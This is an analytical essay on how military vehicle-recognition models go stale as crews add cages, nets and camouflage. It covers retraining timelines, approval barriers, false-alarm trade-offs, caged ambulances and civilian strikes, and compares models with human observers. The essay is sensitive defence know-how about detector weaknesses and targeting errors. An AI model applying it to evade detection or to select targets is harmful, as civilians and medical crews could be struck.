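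Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer, gave the example of an enemy who changes cars every day. A model might be very good at finding a red Toyota when the user suddenly needs to find a white van. Foster mentioned the tyres on Russian bombers, and Moore compared the time it takes to throw tyres on a wing with the time it takes to train a model. Neither official said how long the existing process took, so it is unclear how much time a seven-day model would save. They also didn't say whether the seven days included testing.

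Raft, an American defence software company, won the contract. Soldier Systems Daily's *Raft Awarded Contract for Desert Sentry to Accelerate Operator-Centric AI* (2026) dates Raft's announcement to 22 January 2026, almost 20 months after the solicitation. Raft says CENTCOM held a five-day contest between vendors the previous autumn. The company also says its software needs no programming, works with the NGA's Maven system and allows "model refresh in days".

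That is a vendor's description of its own product, and it omits the recall, the false alarm rate, the number of training pictures and the exact number of "days". CENTCOM's choice of Raft after a practical contest is somewhat better evidence that Raft's software can build models quickly, but it is not evidence that those models find altered vehicles reliably or that units in the field now receive new models within a week.

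If CENTCOM does reach seven days, in the main example it could wait until 26 percent of vehicles carried the new structure and still replace the model before it went stale. Even a mediocre gap filler running alongside the old model could help. If it found a third of the modified vehicles that the old model misses, recall on modified vehicles would rise from 0.55 to 0.70, and the time to the limit would rise from 4.1 to 6 months. But it would also add false alarms, and a model trained in a hurry on a few pictures may produce many.

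### Ukraine's data platforms

Ukraine has concentrated on giving developers recent data. On 20 January 2026, the government announced the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform where approved Ukrainian firms can train and test their models (Hubina, 2026, *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*). The platform is based on software from the American company Palantir. It opened with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed drones (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). Soldiers collect the material, and the ministry planned to expand it gradually.

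More than 100 companies had access to the Brave1 Dataroom by 11 June 2026, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* (Hubina, 2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that real combat data significantly improve accuracy and shorten response times, but it gives no figures for either. Neither of the ministry's announcements states how often companies retrain their models or how soon new footage reaches the platform.

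For ground vehicles, a second platform, Avengers Labs, may matter more. Ukrainian and foreign companies can use it to train models on millions of labelled frames from combat flights. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov described this material as constantly updated, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. DroneXL reports that companies can train on the videos but not take them away. They therefore depend on the ministry to add footage of a new structure.

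Someone has to label new footage before it can be used to update a model. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Walrus, told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning the data, along with training, is always the slowest and most expensive part of the work. He considered label quality far more important than model quality. Other developers complained that footage varies in quality and that units keep it in separate databases. The developers were describing their own work and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its difficulty, but none of them said how many days labelling takes.

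Enabled Intelligence, an American company that offers 500,000 hours of labeled footage from the war in Ukraine, aims to shorten training by sparing customers the manual checks, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*. Such footage could help a company build its first model, but not update it for a covering that crews invent later.

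Ukrainian companies also save time by keeping their models small. CSIS found that they train these models on small data sets, that the models run on cheap chips, and that developers can quickly retrain them as the battlefield changes. Some of the data come from a company's own operations at the front, so it doesn't have to wait for a ministry to provide them. CSIS doesn't say how long retraining takes. Small models may need retraining more often, since the smaller CLIP models in TNO's occlusion tests generally lost more of their accuracy when masks hid part of the vehicle.

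### Approvals and restricted data

Retraining a model in a week is of little use if approval to field it takes six months. Pierson writes that American approval processes keep models from being updated because they treat AI as ordinary software, which a buyer tests once and then leaves alone. Secrecy rules also "routinely prevent developers from accessing the data needed to retrain models as adversaries adapt". She thinks this does the most harm to fine-grained recognition, where developers have to keep updating labels for new variants and camouflage.

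Pierson has inside knowledge of the NGA, so her account of its obstacles should be taken seriously. But she presents the paper as her personal view and argues for faster adoption. She gives no measurements, such as how long approvals take, how often secrecy has delayed retraining or how much accuracy a frozen model has lost. Her statement that freezing a model guarantees obsolescence is too strong, because a frozen model stays usable as long as changes are rare or reduce its recall only slightly.

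Some of the delay also protects against faulty models. Pierson herself explains that models for targeting need testing across sensors, conditions and time. Retraining can damage a model, as TNO found when training CLIP on 12 vehicle types nearly eliminated its recall on a thirteenth. An army that fielded every new version untested could lose the ability to recognize an old class of target when it added a new one.

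She proposes approving the whole process in advance, including retraining, updates and monitoring, so that each new version doesn't need a separate review. In practice, developers would need a standing set of test pictures that covers both old and new vehicles, and every version would have to pass a test on it before use. Somebody with access to secret imagery would have to keep adding to that set. Otherwise, a model could pass every test and still be out of date, because the test pictures would be as old as its training data.

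## What a stale model gets wrong, compared with human observers

A model that passes an out-of-date test can still make four kinds of error in the field. It can miss a target, misidentify a target's type, mistake a friendly vehicle for a hostile one, or mistake a civilian or medical vehicle for a military one. The table gives a made-up example of each error and shows whether a person checking the model's alarms could catch it.

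| Error | Example | Could a person checking alarms catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed target | A tank under a shed scores below the threshold | No, because there is no alarm to check |
| Wrong type | A Leopard 2 gets the label "T-90" | Usually, if the picture is clear |
| Friendly taken for hostile | A Ukrainian T-72 sets off a Ukrainian drone's alarm | Only by knowing where friendly units are |
| Civilian or medical taken for military | An ambulance under a net gets the label "armoured vehicle" | Sometimes, if a marking is visible |

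Naming the wrong type often matters little. A pilot can still attack a T-72 that the software labels a T-90, though an analyst counting T-90s will get the wrong total. The error matters more when the two types belong to different armies. The seven types in TNO's camouflage test included the Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses, and the Russian T-90, but the published scores don't show whether the detector confused the two.

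Recognition models usually have no "friendly" class. The user works out which side a vehicle is on from its type, its location or a painted marking. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s and BMP-2s, so the type is weak evidence, and a cage or shed built over the vehicle can cover the marking.

### How misses turn into false alarms

When enemy vehicles change, the first result is usually more missed vehicles, because the model scores covered tanks lower than bare ones while its scores for barns and bushes stay the same.

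Suppose that raw scores for non-targets follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that scores for tanks follow the same curve shifted up by d. With a threshold of c,

recall = Φ(d − c) and false alarm rate = Φ(−c),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Covering the tanks reduces d, which affects only recall. The table applies the formulas to 100 tanks and 900 other objects.

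| Situation | d | c | Tanks found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare tanks | 3 | 2 | 84 | 20 | 80% |
| Covered tanks | 2 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Covered tanks, lower threshold | 2 | 1 | 84 | 143 | 37% |

Lowering the threshold finds 34 more tanks but adds more than 120 false alarms. No threshold can restore the original performance, because the scores for tanks and non-tanks now overlap more. Restoring it would require a model that better separates covered tanks from their surroundings.

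False alarms can also rise first if the non-targets change. If farmers started parking tractors under nets, for example, a model that had learned to look for netted vehicles would produce more false alarms.

Hasty retraining can add false alarms even if the threshold stays the same. If a developer adds 500 pictures of caged tanks and none of any other caged vehicle, every caged vehicle in the new pictures is a tank, so training gives the cage a large weight. Artificial pictures add another risk because the image editors that Stein and colleagues used sometimes enlarged or removed a vehicle's barrel. The team tested its detectors on military vehicles, so the scores don't measure how often a repaired detector would raise an alarm on a covered civilian vehicle.

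### Cages on ambulances and on both armies' tanks

In early 2022, a roof screen was fairly good evidence that a tank was Russian. Ukrainian crews then built screens too, some on the same Soviet-designed tanks that Russia uses. Manufacturers elsewhere have followed. C4ISRNET's *Vendors push to drone proof vehicles with nets goes beyond Ukraine* (2025) describes a net kit that an Emirati company put on its own armoured personnel carrier.

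Cages and nets have also spread to vehicles that carry the wounded. In April 2026 Germany gave Ukraine's National Guard five more MEDIGUARD armoured medical vehicles, each with an extra frame strung with netting, according to Euromaidan Press' *Germany funds armored medevac fleet for Ukraine* (2026). The German embassy said an earlier one had withstood strikes from three drones. UNN's *Germany handed over MEDIGUARD armored vehicles with drone protection* adds that the mesh covers most of the vehicle's body. Another medical vehicle, the Novator 2S, also has anti-drone nets, according to Censor.NET's *"Ukrainian Armor" hands over new "Novator" armoured vehicle to National Guard*.

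Colonel Ihor Plis of Ukraine's Medical Forces explains the change in another Censor.NET article, *Armored vehicles remain primary means of medical evacuation*. Crews used to move the wounded from armoured vehicles to ordinary ambulances at transfer points, but the kill zone has grown too wide for that. He says the armoured vehicles generally carry electronic warfare equipment. A cage and a jammer might once have helped a model tell a military van from a civilian one, but both now appear on ambulances. These ambulances belong to military units, but the laws of war protect vehicles used only for medical transport.

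A red or white cross is meant to show that protection. In Aktuálně.cz's *Větší riziko smrti než v zákopech. Muž popisuje nejnebezpečnější práci na frontě*, an evacuation driver named Mario describes vehicles that carry only a minimal white cross and that Russian forces attack anyway. Even software that looked for crosses would often miss one this small. With the camera assumed for the striped trucks, a cross half a metre wide fills less than one pixel at 1 km.

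Anti-drone nets now protect civilians too. *A 'human safari'* (Tokariuk, 2025) describes netting over roads in Kherson, and Ukrinform's *Anti-drone nets installed at bus stops in Zaporizhzhia* reports nets at public transport stops. Well-documented cases of buses with their own cages are harder to find, but a bus driving under road netting would still look from above like a vehicle behind mesh.

A model trained before cages existed would probably give a caged ambulance a low score for every class and ignore it, which is the right result here. A model retrained on caged tanks and trucks alone is more dangerous. If 40 percent of military vans and 1 percent of all other vans have a cage, a cage multiplies the odds that a van is military by 40. If the shares later become 60 and 30 percent, the correct multiplier falls to 2. On a road where a tenth of the vans are military, a caged van then has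 an 18 percent chance of being military, but a model that still multiplies by 40 puts it at 82 percent. Ukrainian drones have destroyed trucks on roads that military and civilian vehicles share, as RFE/RL notes, so this kind of error could be deadly.

Pictures of caged ambulances, labelled as ambulances, would correct some of this. They may not be enough for the Novator 2S, which differs from the ordinary Novator 2 mainly in its interior, rear doors and medical equipment. From above and under a net, the two could look almost identical.

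A model could label a ground robot correctly and still direct a weapon at a patient, because robots of the same class carry ammunition and wounded soldiers, sometimes in the same week. Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian unit sent one to fetch a 77-year-old woman near Lyman on 25 April 2026. Ukrainian robots made more than 9,000 supply and evacuation trips in March, and Censor.NET cites a Medical Forces figure that robots handle only about 1 percent of evacuations. Neither number measures the share of robot trips that carry a person.

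### Wrongful strikes and their causes

There appears to be no public case in which investigators traced a wrongful strike to a stale recognition model. The best-known recent wrongful strikes had other causes.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, operators launched it without a radio link towards a petrol station. Its software then chose a target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first such deaths Ukraine has documented.

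Investigators found that the drone's developers had trained it on several kinds of civilian target, including fuel tanks, according to ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*. The model therefore probably picked out the kind of object its developers intended, and the drone then failed to reach it. Retraining on newer pictures would not have corrected the developers' decision to make a civilian object a target.

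Outdated information contributed to the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which Just Security reports killed at least 165 people. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command set the coordinates from that old data.

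The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says it is unclear whether AI played a role, but also mentions an AI-generated target list that included the school. Even if software proposed the site, the known error was in a record that people kept. None of these accounts describes a recognition model misreading an image of the school.

Attacks on ambulances aren't by themselves evidence of a recognition error. Human Rights Watch reports that Russian forces in Kherson used small quadcopters to attack cyclists, passengers on public transport and ambulance crews. Operators steered these drones remotely and could see what they were attacking. The city council counted at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured by drones in Kherson between May and mid-December 2024.

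Stale models may still have caused errors that no one traced. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's software only because its computer module was not encrypted. To attribute an error to drift, they would also need to compare the recovered model's results on pictures of the struck object from before and after it changed. When a target is missed, they have no wreckage to examine.

### How people do with altered vehicles

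Armies have long tested how well soldiers identify vehicles, but mostly vehicles obscured by hills or smoke rather than ones fitted with cages. Shope, Smith and colleagues (1984), in *Evaluation of an Advanced Combat Vehicle Identification (CVI) Training Program (Masking)*, tested a US Army course on identifying 30 vehicles partly hidden by terrain. The pictures showed scale models from three directions. A mild mask covered everything below the top of the tracks, and a stronger one covered everything below the main gun. Soldiers had to say whether each vehicle was friendly or hostile and then name it.

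The course taught five vehicles at a time. An instructor pointed out the useful cues in each picture, the soldiers practised, and a test then gave them eight seconds per picture. The experiment used 43 soldiers to compare the new course with an older one that showed vehicles in the open. Shope and colleagues concluded that the new course was effective for "what is perceptually a very difficult task", and that soldiers improved about as much as with the older course.

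This is evidence that people can learn to identify a vehicle from part of it. But terrain hides the bottom of a tank and leaves the turret visible, while a shed hides the turret and may leave only the bottom visible. A soldier who relies on seeing the turret would lose the same evidence as a model that does.

Soldiers using thermal sights similarly depend on learned cues. O'Kane and O'Connor tested software that taught 109 soldiers the shapes and positions of hot engines and exhausts, and found that it significantly improved their recognition of vehicles. A steel sheet over the engine deck would hide some of those hot spots from the soldiers too. Dyer and O'Kane, in *CVIPlus*, attribute the night-time friendly-fire incidents of the 1991 Gulf War partly to poor training on thermal signatures. The skill also fades after training, so soldiers need retraining even if the vehicles stay the same.

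None of these experiments tested a short briefing or a single photograph. One picture of a tank under a shed would probably teach most observers that such tanks exist. Humphreys expects people to see through the painted stripes easily. TNO tested how well its classifiers learned a new vehicle type from one photograph, but nobody seems to have given people the same test.

A briefing can also cause false alarms. An observer who learns that some tanks are disguised as barns will look harder at every barn and report more of them as tanks. This is much like lowering a model's detection threshold, unless the briefing also explains how to tell them apart, such as by a barrel or fresh track marks.

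The best-known comparison between soldiers and software comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in imagery. According to Kyiv Independent's summary, *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraines battlefields*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, falling to 30 percent in snow. The summary doesn't include a figure for soldiers in snow, how long they had for each picture, or how many false alarms the soldiers or Maven raised.

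Without false alarm rates, we can't tell from the figures whether the soldiers or the model were better at telling tanks from other things. If the soldiers raised an alarm on 10 percent of non-targets and the model on 1 percent, the bell curves used above would give d = 2.28 for the soldiers and 2.58 for the model. If developers lowered the model's threshold until it also found 84 percent of the tanks, its false alarm rate would rise to about 6 percent, still below the soldiers' rate. With some other false alarm rates, the soldiers would have the higher d.

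Maven's accuracy also varied with the task. Its first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The later figure of 60 percent for tanks doesn't mean that the software got worse, because the two tests measured different tasks.

All of these figures describe old software. No newer public test seems to compare people and a current model on the same pictures of caged or netted vehicles. *Evaluation Techniques for Modern Military Camouflage* (2025), a review, concludes that camouflage tests need to cover both human and AI detection.

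### One model in a whole fleet

Autonomous weapons make these errors more serious because many drones can carry copies of one model. Critics can argue that when that model is outdated, every drone makes the same mistake. Defenders can reply that one update corrects all the copies, whereas human observers get tired and commanders have to retrain them one by one.

Amnesty International and Access Now have called on governments and technology companies to stop the spread of military AI, ČT24 reports. They worry both about errors from malfunctions and about how such systems change military operations, so their case doesn't depend on models being out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one whose user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target. With such a weapon, a repeated error could continue for some time because there may be no operator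 watching when the first drone makes it.

Defense News quotes Yevhenii Lesin, a deputy commander in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, defending autonomy as "a tool designed to lift a human's burden". He argues that it saves lives and leaves people time for decisions. *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, in International Business Times, reports developers' claims that drones that choose their own targets can be more precise than a remote pilot, but the article names no developer and gives no figures.

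Published hit rates don't show how a stale model's errors compare with those of human observers. The Fourth Law claims that its module makes drones hit two to five times as often, but the module helps a drone reach its target, and that figure counts an accurate hit on the wrong van as a success.

Copies of a model share blind spots, as critics say, because they give the same output for the same picture, while two pilots may disagree. But drones approach from different angles and in different light, so some copies would recognise a vehicle that others miss. The variety of AI systems in use in Ukraine should also keep one faulty model from affecting every drone. This protection is weaker if their developers train on the same government footage, because the models could then all lack examples of the same new structure.

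People can share blind spots too. The army may have contributed to friendly fire in 1991 by giving many soldiers the same inadequate thermal training. Corrections don't always spread quickly among people either. Years before the Minab strike, an intelligence analyst noted that the site had changed, but others missed the note and the computer systems didn't pass it on, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

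Fatigue is also a problem for human observers. Trajectory Magazine describes labelling imagery as tedious work that leads to burnout and mistakes. But people also label the images used to train the models, so some of those mistakes end up in the software.

Whether the model or human observers make fewer errors depends largely on how soon the model is updated. Suppose a fleet encounters 20 caged ambulances a day. A stale model marks 80 percent of them as military, and an updated one marks 2 percent. Human pilots get 10 percent wrong throughout the year, or 730 in total. The model makes 16 errors a day before the update and 0.4 a day afterwards, so it makes fewer errors than the pilots over the year only if the update arrives within about 37 days.

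| Assumption | Latest useful update |
|---|---|
| One change a year, people never improve | 37 days |
| One change a year, a briefing halves human errors after a week | 14 days |
| A new change every three months, people never improve | 9 days |

CENTCOM's seven-day goal would meet all three limits, while a three-month refresh time would meet none. The result also depends on the updated model being much better than a person. If a medical vehicle looks the same as a troop carrier from above, no update could bring the error rate down to 2 percent.

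An update also has to reach the drones. The US Air Force's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy software in flight, which suggests that crews can load new software without changing the aircraft. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, so nobody could have corrected them after launch. Drones in storage or with frontline units would keep the old model until someone installed the new one.

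A bad update can affect a whole fleet at once. If retraining a model reduced its recall on one vehicle type, as in TNO's tests, every system using the new version would miss more vehicles of that type. An army could limit the damage by giving each new version to a few units first, but the other units would then have to use the stale model for longer.
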